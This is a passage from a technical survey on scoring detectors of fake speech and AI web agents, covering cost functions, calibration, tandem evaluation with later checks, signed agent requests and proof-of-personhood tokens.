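ASVspoof 5 ended the EER's remaining use as a main measure, and Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The EER's threshold comes from the test labels, which an operator does not have, and it treats the two errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. They still think the EER is acceptable in pilot studies that test only whether a detector can separate real speech from fake, and they report it as a secondary measure so that readers can compare editions.

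### The detection cost function

The replacement starts from the average cost of a decision. Write π for the share of visits that agents make, C_FR for the cost of a false rejection (flagging a person) and C_FA for the cost of a false acceptance (letting an agent in). P_FR and P_FA are the two error rates. The average cost per visit is

C_FR × (1 − π) × P_FR + C_FA × π × P_FA

Dividing by C_FA × π gives the detection cost function (DCF) in the form that ASVspoof 5 uses:

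DCF = β × P_FR + P_FA, where β = (C_FR × (1 − π)) / (C_FA × π)

β is the weight on false rejections. The division does not change which detector or threshold is cheapest, and it makes the result easier to read. A system that lets everyone in has no false rejections and a false acceptance rate of 100%, so its DCF is 1. Any detector with a DCF above 1 costs more than having no detector.

For the website, with equal costs, β = 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The detector's DCF is 99 × 0.03 + 0.03 = 3.0, which is the threefold increase in errors found above.

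Wang and colleagues set the cost of rejecting real speech at 1, the cost of accepting a fake at 10 and the share of fakes at 5%, so β = (1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05) = 1.90. With this weight, the same detector has a DCF of 1.90 × 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.087. The detector would remove 91% of the cost of fakes in the organisers' scenario, but it triples the cost for the website.

The website's β would fall to 1.90 only if letting in one agent did as much harm as flagging 52 people. That could be true of a bank, but hardly of a shop that loses a sale whenever it turns a customer away. The harm of flagging a person also depends on what happens next, since a short CAPTCHA is much less annoying than a refusal.

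NIST has used this kind of cost function since 1996 in its speaker recognition evaluations, which have focused on uses such as surveillance, where the voice of interest is rare. Kinnunen and colleagues point out that the evaluator chooses the costs before seeing any scores. A tester who chose β afterwards could pick the value that made a favourite detector look best.

### How the best threshold moves

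The threshold with the lowest expected loss has a simple formula if the scores are log-likelihood ratios. A log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of the probability of the evidence if the visitor is a person, divided by its probability if the visitor is an agent. A score of 0 means that the evidence is equally probable in both cases. A score of −4.6 means that it is about 99 times more probable if the visitor is an agent.

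The site should let a visitor in when the score is at least −log β. With β = 99, the threshold is −4.60. At that score, the evidence favours "agent" by 99 to 1, which only makes the odds even because people are 99 times as common as agents. The threshold in ASVspoof 5 was −log 1.90, or −0.64.

The next table compares several thresholds on the same million visits. In this hypothetical example, the scores of people and of agents follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the EER is 3% and the scores are true log-likelihood ratios.

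| Assumption behind the threshold | β | Threshold | People flagged | Agents let in | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 1 | 0 | 29,700 | 300 | 30,000 |
| ASVspoof 5 costs and share of fakes | 1.90 | −0.64 | 19,900 | 440 | 20,300 |
| 1% agents, each costing ten times a flagged person | 9.9 | −2.29 | 6,300 | 1,020 | 7,300 |
| 1% agents, equal costs | 99 | −4.60 | 950 | 2,550 | 3,500 |
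| No detector | – | – | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At the lowest threshold, the detector catches only three-quarters of the agents, but it makes about a third as many errors as there would be without a detector, for a DCF of 0.35. The scores are the same in every row, so the threshold alone determines whether the detector triples the errors or cuts them by 65%.

A site can also use two thresholds. It could block visitors who score below −4.60 and show a CAPTCHA to those between −4.60 and −0.64. In the example, this would block 950 people and show a CAPTCHA to about 19,000 others and roughly 2,100 agents. Some of those agents would solve it, so the second threshold would stop fewer than that.

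A large β also makes a detector harder to test. With β = 99, even a detector that catches every agent scores worse than no detector if it rejects more than one person in 99. By the formula used earlier for unseen agents, ruling that out with 95% confidence would take a test of 296 people with no false rejections. FP-Agent had only 56 students, and some other agent studies had fewer people. Studies of that size can show that agents and people behave differently, but not that a detector would be worth running on a site where agents are rare.

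### Choosing a share that nobody knows

β depends on the share of agents, which the site does not know. Kinnunen and colleagues make the same point about spoofing attacks: a bank that could count the attacks would already be able to detect them. The evaluator therefore has to assume a share. The assumed share need not match the test data, as Yamagishi and colleagues also say of the 2021 edition. About 80% of the utterances in the main ASVspoof 5 evaluation set were fake, while the cost function assumed 5%. This works because each error rate is a share of its own group.

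A site can estimate the share from its detector's output, but it has to correct for errors. The detector with 3% error rates flags 3.94% of visits, almost four times the true share of agents. The correction is

estimated share = (flagged share − P_FR) / (1 − P_FR − P_FA)

which gives (0.0394 − 0.03) / 0.94 = 1.0%. The answer is very sensitive to the false rejection rate. If the detector really rejects 3.5% of people and the site still believes it is 3%, the estimate comes out at 1.5%.

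The assumed share can also change which detector looks best. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) reports that the ranking of countermeasures may change with the assumed share of spoofing attacks, most clearly on the 2017 data. When that share was 0.1%, even a strong 2019 countermeasure barely reduced the joint cost, because there were so few attacks to stop. Similarly, the invented detector's lowest possible DCF, with equal costs, is 0.21 if agents make 5% of visits, 0.35 at 1% and 0.58 at 0.1%. A tester should publish results for several shares, so that a site can look up the share closest to its own guess.

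### Minimum cost, actual cost and calibration

ASVspoof 5 ranked the teams by minimum DCF, which is computed at whichever threshold works best on the test data. Like the EER threshold, this threshold can only be found using the test labels. The actual DCF is computed at the threshold −log β, which the tester can write down before the test begins. The actual DCF is never lower than the minimum, and the gap between them is the increase caused by a badly placed threshold.

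ASVspoof 5 published both minimum and actual DCF. Wang and colleagues argue that a high actual DCF could mean that a detector cannot separate real from fake, that its scores are on the wrong scale, or both. Improving the separation can take many design experiments, while correcting the scale is usually easy. Ranking by actual DCF alone could therefore place a promising detector too low.

That is a good reason for researchers to look at the minimum, but a site that installs a detector pays the actual cost.

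Neither DCF covers more than one value of β. The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, tests whether scores work as log-likelihood ratios across the whole range. With s for a score, it is

Cllr = ½ × [average over people of log₂(1 + e^(−s)) + average over agents of log₂(1 + e^s)]

A person who scores 5 adds almost nothing to the first average (0.01), while a person who scores −5 adds 7.2, so confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply. A detector that gives every visitor a score of 0 provides no evidence and has a Cllr of 1. Lower is better, and a Cllr above 1 means a site would be better off ignoring the scores than taking them at face value. One ASVspoof 5 entry had an EER of 6.0% and a Cllr of 2.32. It ranked most recordings correctly, but the scores themselves were badly misleading.

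### The winner that accepted everything

Team T45 won the open condition, but at the preset threshold it did no better than accepting every utterance.

| Team | Rank | Minimum DCF | Actual DCF | Cllr | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 1 | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 | 2.6% |
| T36 | 2 | 0.094 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 3.4% |
| T27 | 3 | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 | 3.4% |

T36 and T27 separate real from fake speech about equally well, but only T27 was any use at the preset threshold.

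T45's scores all lay between 0 and 1, like probabilities, but the preset threshold was −0.64, so every recording passed. T27 had rescaled its scores with logistic regression, which uses labelled development data to choose a multiplier and an offset that turn raw scores into approximate log-likelihood ratios.

Wang and colleagues then applied the logit function, log(y / (1 − y)), to T45's scores, which turns a probability of 0.5 into a score of 0 and 0.01 into −4.6. After this change, only recordings with an original score of at least 0.345 passed, whereas before all of them did. T45's costs fell sharply over a wide range of assumed shares of fakes, and came much closer to those of an ideal calibration fitted with the test labels. The minimum DCF and the EER did not change, because the logit keeps the recordings in the same order.

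The logit works only on scores that are probabilities, and it needs a correction if the training data had unequal numbers of real and fake examples. If a network was trained on nine fakes for every real recording, its probabilities reflect that ratio, and the correction must remove the effect.

Of the 34 open entries, 14, including T45, had an actual DCF of exactly 1.0, and one was slightly worse. If the organisers had ranked by actual DCF, T27 would have won, the entries in sixth and twelfth place would have come second and third, and T45 would have tied for 20th. In the closed condition, the winner's DCF was 0.244 at the best threshold and 0.996 at the preset one, while the third-placed team had 0.298 at both. The organisers encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios but did not require them, so these results are weak evidence of how well the teams could have calibrated their detectors.

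### Calibration on one population may not hold on another

Logistic regression fits the scores to the data the developer has. In *WeDefense*, a toolkit for building fake-audio detectors, Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) fitted the regression on the ASVspoof 5 development set, then measured the actual DCF on that set and on the evaluation set.

| Detector | Development set, before | Development set, after | Evaluation set, before | Evaluation set, after |
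|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a pre-trained speech model | 0.121 | 0.047 | 0.417 | 0.224 |
| ResNet18, without pre-training | 0.741 | 0.283 | 0.887 | 0.723 |

Calibration cut the cost by about 60% for both detectors on the development set, but on the evaluation set it cut the cost by only 46% for the pre-trained detector and 18% for ResNet18. Some of the remaining cost is unrelated to calibration, because both detectors also separated real from fake less well on the evaluation set. In theory, the scores should have been calibrated from the start, because Zhang and colleagues had converted them from the networks' probabilities with a correction for unequal classes. They attribute the miscalibration to overfitting and differences between training and test data.

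The loss can be much larger when the test data come from a different collection. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) took a well-known detector trained on the 2019 data, set its threshold where the two error rates were equal on that data, and applied both unchanged to other collections.

| Test data | EER | Real speech rejected at the old threshold | Fakes accepted at the old threshold |
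|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021 deepfake task (sample) | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% |

The detector rejected almost four out of five real recordings, although its EER of 11.2% suggests that it was mediocre but usable. This happened because the real speech from the internet scored far lower than the studio speech on which the researchers had set the threshold. Lowering the threshold would have helped, but an operator without labelled recordings would not have known how far to lower it.

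Zhou and Wang then tried seven corrections that need no labels. Three of them only rescale or shift the scores, and Zhou and Wang show that such corrections cannot change the EER. If a correction keeps the scores in order, every threshold on the new scores accepts the same recordings as some threshold on the old ones, so the possible pairs of error rates stay the same. A lower EER reported after such a correction is probably the result of a mistake or leaked labels.

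Rescaling can still move the scores towards a better threshold. One correction treated the top quarter of the scores as real speech and the bottom quarter as fake, then calibrated on those guesses. On In-the-Wild, it cut the share of real speech rejected from 78.7% to 47.3%. On the 2021 sample, where 96% of the recordings were fake, both quarters were mostly fakes, and the recalibrated detector accepted everything. No correction helped on both collections. The study covers one detector, and the 2021 sample has only 1,149 real recordings, but the weakness of this correction follows from its assumption that the top quarter is real and the bottom quarter is fake. On a website where agents make 1% of visits, almost all visits in the bottom quarter would be human, and a threshold between the two quarters would flag at least a quarter of all visits.

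A threshold can also fail on new attacks. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of gender bias in audio deepfake detectors, reports that the false positive rate (the share of real speech flagged as fake) rose above 70% when a threshold calibrated for one attack was applied to another.

Recalibrating on the right population corrects a detector's overall false positive rate, but some groups of people may still be falsely flagged more often than others. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) tested 16 detectors of fake video on three collections of real conversations, with each detector's threshold reset for each collection so that it would flag about 5% of the real clips. People who were not speaking were still falsely flagged more often than people who were, by all 16 detectors on one collection and by 15 of the 16 on each of the other two. The difference was statistically supported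 for all 16 detectors on the first collection, and for 8 and 11 on the others.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can even out the false positives. In the gender study, it almost eliminated the gap between women and men, but when the training data were mostly female, it also reduced the share of fakes caught from 97–99% to 84–92%. None of the six calibration methods changed the 1.3-percentage-point gap in EER, not even one that used the test labels. On a website, if people who use only a keyboard get a more lenient threshold, an agent can get it too by using only the keyboard.

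### One threshold for 31 datasets

Reporting a separate EER for each test dataset gives a detector a new ideal threshold every time. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães et al., 2025), a toolkit that runs one detector on 31 datasets, therefore reports accuracy at a single preset threshold of 0.5. A common baseline detector trained on the 2019 data had a median accuracy of 83%.

| Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
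| ASVspoof 2019, and the 2021 telephone and deepfake tasks | Over 90% |
| DiffuseOrConfuse (fakes from diffusion models) | 96% |
| DFADD (fakes from diffusion and similar models) | 42% |
| SRC4VC (Japanese speech) | 26% |
| WaveFake (real speech rebuilt by a vocoder) | 2% |

Two of the datasets contain the same general type of fake, but accuracy was 96% on one and 42% on the other. The detector also flagged 82% of real recordings that speech-enhancement software had cleaned up. That would be a serious problem on video calls, where such software is common.

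Accuracy depends on the mix of real and fake examples. About 90% of the 2019 evaluation data and 96% of the 2021 deepfake data is fake, so a detector that called everything fake would score about that well on each. Accuracy also depends on how the examples are labeled. Zhu and colleagues label speech rebuilt by a vocoder as real, and the detector called nearly all of it fake, so it scored 2% on WaveFake. If that speech were labeled fake, the detector's accuracy would be about 98%.

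Testers should still use a single threshold, but for each dataset they should report the two error rates at that threshold instead of the accuracy.

### Pooled, average or worst

A test with many agents and several groups of people produces dozens of error rates, and readers usually want a single figure. Pooling combines all the visits and applies one threshold. This resembles real use, but the agent with the most visits has the most influence on the result.

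Kwok and colleagues show how strongly the number of recordings in each set can influence the EER threshold. They paired one set of recordings with each of two others. The threshold was −3.78 with the first partner and 1.95 with the second. When they merged all three sets, it was −3.67, almost the same as with the first partner alone. It moved towards 1.95 when they kept only 10% or 1% of the first partner's recordings, even though the score for each recording stayed the same.

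Averaging a separate EER for each attack gives every attack the same weight, but it hides the extra error from using a single threshold, as it did in the 2015 challenge. This extra error also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a detector on seven combinations of data and tested it on 14 datasets. The pooled EER, which uses a single threshold, was higher than the average EER for all seven combinations, by 1.6 to 6.1 percentage points. The version trained on ASVspoof 5 alone and the version trained on the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data together had the same average EER, 11.7%, but their pooled EERs were 15.2% and 14.1%, so the second works better with a single threshold.

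Fixing the threshold first removes most of this trouble. The tester then computes each agent's false acceptance rate and combines the rates using weights that suit the question.

| What the reader wants to know | Figure to report |
|---|---|
| How many errors a particular site will see | Rates weighted by each agent's expected share of visits |
| Which detector copes better with agents in general | Average over agents, each with the same weight |
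| What an operator who can choose any agent could achieve | The agent that gets through most often |
| What the developer should fix | Every agent and every group of people separately |

Kwok and colleagues argue for reporting the worst case because attackers will choose it. This argument is strong for a bank but weaker for a shop, whose customers choose an agent because it books flights well and don't care whether a detector can recognise it.

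Chance can also inflate the measured miss rate of the worst agent. Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of 5% for each of 20 agents, and the tester records 50 visits from each. There is a 54% chance that the detector will miss six or more visits from at least one agent, giving that agent a measured miss rate of 12% or higher. The tester can avoid this bias by using half of the visits to find the worst agent and the other half to measure its miss rate.

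### What the 2026 agent studies measure

Most of the agent studies from 2026 use measures from general machine learning.

| Study | Main measures | Effect of the share of agents in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | Detection rate, precision, recall, F1, AUC | Changes precision and F1 |
| Kang and colleagues | Accuracy, F1 | Changes both |
| Xu and Li | Accuracy | Changes it |
| FP-Agent | F1 | Changes it |
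| Fayolle and colleagues | Accuracy, and which defences each agent passed | Changes accuracy |
| *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* | AUC | None, but AUC involves no threshold |

Precision, recall, F1 and AUC don't include a cost for each error or an assumed share of agents. Precision is the share of flagged visits that are agents, recall is the share of agents that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two. The detector with 3% error rates has an F1 of 0.97 when half of the test visits are agents, but 0.39 on the website where 1% are agents. Its AUC is 0.996 in both cases, which looks excellent even though the detector would flag 29,700 people on that website.

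Choudhary and colleagues describe a detector that uses only two measurements, the rate of mouse events and the share of clicks that follow a sudden jump of the pointer. Agents made up a third of their test sessions, and the detector caught all of them with a precision of 0.994, which corresponds to flagging about 0.3% of the non-agent sessions. Suppose a website has 10,000 agent sessions and a million human ones. If the detector still caught every agent and flagged people at the same rate, it would flag about 3,000 human sessions, and its precision would be 77%. The 0.3% is uncertain because it comes from roughly one session among about 300.

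A detector can also falsely reject people by labelling them as bots, an error that a measure covering only humans and agents would miss. One of Choudhary and colleagues' full detectors, a neural network, labelled about 1.5% of people as bots, although it made no mistakes about agents. At that rate, a site that blocks both bots and agents would turn away 14,850 of its 990,000 human visitors. The researchers deliberately made some of their simulated bots resemble people, so results on real traffic might be better or worse.

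They deserve credit for publishing precision next to detection rates. The precision of 33% revealed the flaw in their one-measurement detector, which labelled every visitor an agent. On the website, the same detector's precision would be 1%.

### What an agent-detector report should state

Zhou and Wang recommend publishing both error rates at a threshold carried over from the training data, next to the EER, and testing any automatic recalibration with at least two different shares of fakes. An agent-detector report needs that and a few other things:

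1. The assumed share of agents, the cost of each error and the resulting β, all chosen before anyone scores the test data, with results for several other values of β.
2. How the tester fixed the threshold, on which visits and on what date.
3. The false rejection rate for each group of people and the false acceptance rate for each agent at that threshold, with the number of people and the number of agents.
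4. The actual and minimum DCF, and Cllr if the detector's scores are meant to be log-likelihood ratios.
5. The results of the same threshold on at least one other website.
6. The expected number of errors per million visits, with the figure for no detector beside it.
7. A file of scores with labels, so that others can calculate the cost for their own β.

For the invented detector, the main table might look like this, with β = 99 and the threshold at −4.60:

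| Test | People rejected | Agents accepted | Actual DCF | Errors per million visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 0.1% | 25% | 0.35 | 3,500 |
| Second site, same threshold | 0.5% | 25% | 0.75 | 7,500 |
| No detector | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 10,000 |

The false rejection rate on the second site is still only half a percent, but the detector has lost more than half of its value. A site with a different share of agents can recalculate the last two columns from the two error rates.

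## Scoring the detector with the system it protects

The detection cost function penalizes every agent that gets past the detector equally. That is too simple for a site that runs another check afterwards, because some of those agents will fail it. A voice countermeasure is also followed by another check, the speaker verifier, and speech researchers have developed ways to score the two together.

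### Why some missed fakes do no harm

Kinnunen and colleagues introduced the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) in 2018 by comparing two fakes. The first sounds natural but nothing like the customer. The countermeasure will probably miss it, but a good verifier will reject it as the wrong person, so the miss does the bank little harm. The second closely copies the customer's voice, and the verifier nearly always accepts it, so if the countermeasure misses it, the attacker gets into the account. The EER weights both misses equally.

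Errors on real customers add up instead, because a customer has to pass both systems. The verifier cannot make up for a countermeasure that rejects real speech, so every imperfect countermeasure makes the bank turn away some real customers, even in a month when nobody attacks.

### Counting the joint errors

The evaluator first assumes what share of trials, called the prior, belongs to each of three kinds. For the 2019 challenge, Elabid and Arar list priors of 94.05% for the right speaker, 0.95% for a wrong person and 5% for a spoof. Rejecting the right speaker carried a penalty of 1, and accepting a wrong person or a spoof carried a penalty of 10.

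The next table applies those values to 100,000 calls, with invented error rates. The countermeasure rejects 3% of real speech and passes 3% of fakes. The verifier rejects 1% of customers and accepts 1% of wrong people and 60% of fakes.

| Caller | Calls | Error | Rate | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 94,050 | Countermeasure rejects | 3% | 2,822 | 2,822 |
| Customer | 94,050 | Countermeasure passes, verifier rejects | 97% × 1% | 912 | 912 |
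| Wrong person | 950 | Both accept | 97% × 1% | 9 | 92 |
| Fake | 5,000 | Both accept | 3% × 60% | 90 | 900 |

The total is 4,726, or 0.047 per call. Without a countermeasure, it would be about 31,000, nearly all from the 3,000 fakes the verifier accepts.

In symbols, let r and a be the countermeasure's false rejection and false acceptance rates. Let R be the verifier's rate of rejecting customers, W its rate of accepting wrong people and S its rate of accepting fakes. Then

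t-DCF = C_FR × π_customer × [r + (1 − r) × R] + C_FA × π_wrong × (1 − r) × W + C_FA × π_fake × a × S

Now suppose the fakes are so poor that the verifier accepts only 1% of them, the same rate as for strangers. The cost without a countermeasure falls to 1,536. Adding the same countermeasure raises it to 3,841, because it turns away 2,822 customers to stop fakes that the verifier would mostly have rejected anyway.

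The bank can run either system first, or both at once. The errors are the same in each case, since a caller gets in only if both systems accept.

### Where the rankings agreed and where they parted

Kinnunen and colleagues recalculated the results of the ten best entries from 2015 and from 2017, using one verifier for each year's data and three assumed shares of fakes. The table shows some of the recalculated results. The costs are not normalised, so they are comparable only within one year and one column.

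| Entry | EER | t-DCF, 0.1% fakes | t-DCF, 1% fakes | t-DCF, 5% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, no countermeasure | – | 0.1709 | 0.2146 | 0.4061 |
| 2015, A | 1.57% | 0.1665 | 0.1696 | 0.1735 |
| 2015, B | 2.55% | 0.1661 | 0.1670 | 0.1684 |
| 2015, D | 3.65% | 0.1662 | 0.1677 | 0.1718 |
| 2017, no countermeasure | – | 0.0307 | 0.1016 | 0.4169 |
| 2017, S01 | 6.92% | 0.0277 | 0.0646 | 0.1126 |
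| 2017, S02 | 12.41% | 0.0305 | 0.0984 | 0.1847 |
| 2017, S06 | 17.96% | 0.0291 | 0.0856 | 0.2429 |

In 2015, entry A had the lowest EER, but B had the lowest t-DCF at every assumed share of fake calls, and D also beat A on t-DCF each time. When fakes made up 0.1% of calls, the ten entries from 2015 had almost the same t-DCF, because nearly all of it came from the verifier's own mistakes. In 2017, S01 was best on every measure. S02 had the second-lowest EER. It also ranked second on t-DCF if 5% of calls were fake, but only ninth of ten if 1% were.

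*Audio Spoofing Verification using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks by Transfer Learning* (2020) reports that, on the 2019 data, the correlation between the two measures was 0.969 for synthetic and converted speech and 0.997 for replay. Even at that level of correlation, the measures can rank systems with similar scores differently, and the top systems usually have similar scores.

For a fixed verifier, the formula becomes much simpler. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* rewrites it as

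t-DCF = C₀ + C₁ × r + C₂ × a

C₀ is the cost of the verifier's own errors, which would remain even with a perfect countermeasure. The ratio C₁/C₂ takes the place of β in the ordinary detection cost function, but it depends on how many fakes the verifier accepts. In the bank example, the ratio is about 3 when the verifier accepts 60% of fakes and about 186 when it accepts 1%. A countermeasure in front of a verifier that accepts few fakes should therefore rarely reject anyone.

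The best 2019 entry against synthetic and converted speech had a normalised t-DCF of 0.069 at the countermeasure threshold that worked best on the test data. The verifier's own errors accounted for 0.063 of that. In another experiment, the researchers first reset the verifier's threshold using development data. The same entry then had a t-DCF of 0.037 at the countermeasure threshold that worked best on the test data, but 0.326 at the one that had worked best on the development data. For the best entry against replay, the two figures were almost identical (0.0715 and 0.0718), probably because one simulation had produced all the replays.

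### One score for the whole system

The t-DCF needs separate scores from a countermeasure and a verifier. Many newer systems fuse the two or use a single network that produces one score. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, therefore proposed an "architecture-agnostic" cost function, which needs only the final score:

a-DCF = C_FR × π_customer × P_customer + C_FA × π_wrong × P_wrong + C_FA × π_fake × P_fake

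P_customer is the share of customers that the whole system rejects, and P_wrong and P_fake are the shares of wrong people and fakes that it accepts. The evaluator measures all three directly at one threshold. The evaluator can also score a system with a separate countermeasure and verifier. That system outputs the verifier's score when the countermeasure accepts, and minus infinity when it does not.

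The 2022 challenge on spoofing-aware verification ranked such systems by an EER that pooled wrong speakers and fakes. Shim and colleagues advise against this metric because its value changes with the mix of the two in the test data.

Shim and colleagues also ran a verifier followed by a countermeasure, with two different verifier thresholds. The a-DCF was 0.155 with the lenient threshold and 0.022 with the strict one. That makes sense, since a lenient verifier lets strangers through and a countermeasure isn't designed to reject a stranger's real voice. The t-DCF was instead lower with the lenient threshold, at 0.026 against 0.038. They do not explain the reversal, but one possible cause is the normalisation, which for the t-DCF depends on the verifier's errors.

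ASVspoof 5 used the a-DCF to rank its second track. The weights were 1.58 for rejected customers, 0.16 for accepted wrong people and 0.84 for accepted fakes, so a system that let everyone in would score 1. Wang and colleagues report these results:

| Condition | Best minimum a-DCF | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (restricted training data) | 0.28 | More than half of the entries beat the organisers' verifier running without a countermeasure |
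| Open (pre-trained models allowed) | 0.07 | Second to fifth place scored between 0.11 and 0.14 |

The best open entry's error score was 93% lower than that of a system that accepts everyone, and the best closed entry's was 72% lower. Both figures depend on a threshold chosen with the test labels. The track also excluded the speech that the organisers had compressed with Encodec, MP3 or M4A, so these systems were not tested on the codec that was hardest for countermeasures.

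A large minority of the closed entries could not beat a verifier with no protection. The leading teams seem to have thought the countermeasure was the weak point, since they combined between 3 and 12 countermeasure models with only one or two verifiers. *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) trains a combined system on a smoothed version of the a-DCF.

The t-DCF again ranked the teams somewhat differently. Among closed entries that also supplied separate scores, team T47 had the lowest t-DCF, at 0.53, but came second to T45 on the a-DCF. For the t-DCF, the organisers replaced each team's verifier with their own, so building a better verifier did not improve a team's result.

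### Two agent detectors and a later check

Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website, 800 of them crude and 200 capable. A later check stops 90% of the crude agents and none of the capable ones. Detector A catches 95% of crude agents and 50% of capable ones. Detector B catches 80% of both kinds.

| Agents | A misses | Also pass the later check | B misses | Also pass the later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
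| 800 crude | 40 | 4 | 160 | 16 |
| 200 capable | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 140 | 104 | 200 | 56 |

Tested alone, A looks better than B because it misses 60 fewer agents. With the later check in place, A lets through almost twice as many agents as B, because A's strength is mostly in catching agents that the later check would have stopped anyway.

The usual t-DCF calculation would get this wrong. It multiplies the overall share of fakes that the countermeasure misses by the overall share that the verifier accepts. On its own, the later check would accept 280 of the 1,000 agents, or 28%. The calculation therefore gives 39 agents for A (14% × 28%) and 56 for B (20% × 28%). A appears better, but the true figures are 104 for A and 56 for B.

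The multiplication fails because A tends to miss the same agents as the later check. *Tandem Assessment* defends the independence assumption on the practical grounds that separate teams can develop the two systems on separate data and that the systems look for different things. But its own results show the danger of this assumption, because the verifier's weakness varied a good deal between kinds of synthetic and converted speech. Calculating the cost separately for each kind of fake and then adding the results would largely fix the problem. The a-DCF avoids it altogether by running the whole system on every trial.

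Which detector is better also depends on the mix of agents. A is better only if fewer than about one agent in 21 is capable. Since agents are improving, a site that chose A when most agents were crude scripts could soon need B.

Wrongly rejected people should also be counted across both the detector and the later check. If the detector rejects 2% of people and the later check rejects 3%, together they reject between 3% and 5%, depending on how many people fail both. Someone using a remote desktop might well fail both.

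A tester should therefore run both checks on every visit, including those the detector would have blocked. In live operation, blocked visits never reach the later check, so ordinary logs don't contain its decisions on them. Different groups can still supply the two checks. In *ASVspoof 2019*, the organisers supplied the verifier, and participants submitted only countermeasure scores. A website could similarly publish its later check's decision on each test visit, group the agents by type, and let detector makers compete on the detector alone.

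### What the later check is on a website

Few websites have anything as direct as a speaker verifier, but most have some later obstacle.

| Site | Later check | Agents it mostly stops | Agents that can still do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid survey | Tests for careless or contradictory answers, and one payment per verified person | Scripts that answer at random, and one operator with many accounts | An agent that answers sensibly from a real member's account |
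| Ticket sale | A limit per buyer, and names checked at the door | Bulk buyers with few identities | Bulk buyers with many borrowed identities |
| Sign-up form | Confirmation by email or phone, and limits on what new accounts can do | Scripts with invented addresses | Agents with working mailboxes or phone numbers |

The other sites also have users like the panel member who answers a survey twice. A professional ticket reseller, for example, is human, so the agent detector should pass them, but the later check should reject them.

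Unlike a verifier, a rate limit caps the damage without judging each visitor. If a ticket site sells at most four tickets per person, an agent that buys two for a fan does no harm, and the tester could give that false acceptance zero weight. The harm depends on how many tickets a reseller's agents obtain in total, so the test should count tickets as well as visits.

The limit protects a survey much less, because one plausible answer from one agent is already a false result, and the later check is weakest against agents that answer plausibly. A survey detector should therefore resemble B, performing best on capable agents even if it catches fewer agents overall.

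### Agents that identify themselves

Some agents can identify themselves, so the site doesn't have to detect them. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* describes a method in which an agent's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key, and the site checks the signature. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that an end user directs, that runs on infrastructure that signs its requests, and that follows Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* adds conditions on behaviour, including reasonable request rates.

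A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a mouse movement, but it covers only agents whose operators choose to sign their requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 21 of 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

Operators also have a reason not to declare their agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that a client that declared itself an AI lost access to 20–25% of the sites that served it when it used a browser's name. The study recommends signed requests, since sites were mostly reacting to a name that anyone could type. In a test of four merchants, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) found that shops stopped declared agents but not an assistant working in its user's browser. That test used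 one assistant and one person, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

Signatures may become more common. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that the standards group for Web Bot Auth adopted a draft protocol in September 2026. The draft has no standard way to state which user sent the agent or what that user has allowed it to do. A shop could confirm that a request came from a particular company's agent without knowing whether the customer had approved the purchase.

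### Proof that a person stands behind a visit

A more radical proposal is to stop looking for agents and ask every visitor to prove that a person is responsible for the visit. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, argues that puzzles and network addresses have both failed as signs of a person, and builds a replacement on the digital identity wallets that EU states must offer their residents:

1. The person's wallet shows a national identity credential to an issuer, without revealing any attributes such as a name.
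2. The issuer signs a fixed number of tokens, k, for a set period. It signs them blind, meaning that it cannot recognise them later.
3. The browser spends one token to open a session on a site. The site learns only that a trusted issuer signed it.

The design limits how many visitors one person can appear to be. With k = 1, an attacker who wanted 10,000 accounts in one period would need tokens from 10,000 people. That is much harder than getting past a CAPTCHA, and it does not get easier as agents improve.

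Two details weaken the limit for now. Today's wallets let a person hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and the limit applies to each pseudonym. Stored tokens also have to cover every site a person visits, so the issuer must set k well above one. If people need 200 tokens a week for ordinary browsing, one person could use all 200 on the same sign-up form. A separate pseudonym for each site would solve this, but current wallets do not support it.

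The design also cannot tell a person from that person's agent. Porcelli acknowledges this and considers it a feature, because people may delegate to software within their own quota. The design cannot distinguish delegated tokens from rented ones either. Porcelli notes that users of Idena, an earlier proof-of-personhood system, rented out their keys to people who ran many identities at once.

Browser makers are working on a looser version. *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Cloudflare is developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla Firefox, Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge. A site that already knows a user would issue them anonymous tokens to use on other sites. Mozilla (2026) argues that bots do harm by operating beyond human scale, so a site needs only a rate limit tied to something scarce and doesn't need to know who the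 visitor is. Porcelli objects that an account or a phone number costs an attacker no more than it costs an ordinary user.

Mozilla's argument is convincing for ticket sales and sign-up forms, where harm grows with volume. It does not help a survey company, for which one agent per real person is still too many. A site that accepted only tokens would also reject everyone without one, including people outside the participating countries and people who do not want a wallet. Detection is still necessary for surveys, and for visitors to other sites who have neither a signature nor a token.

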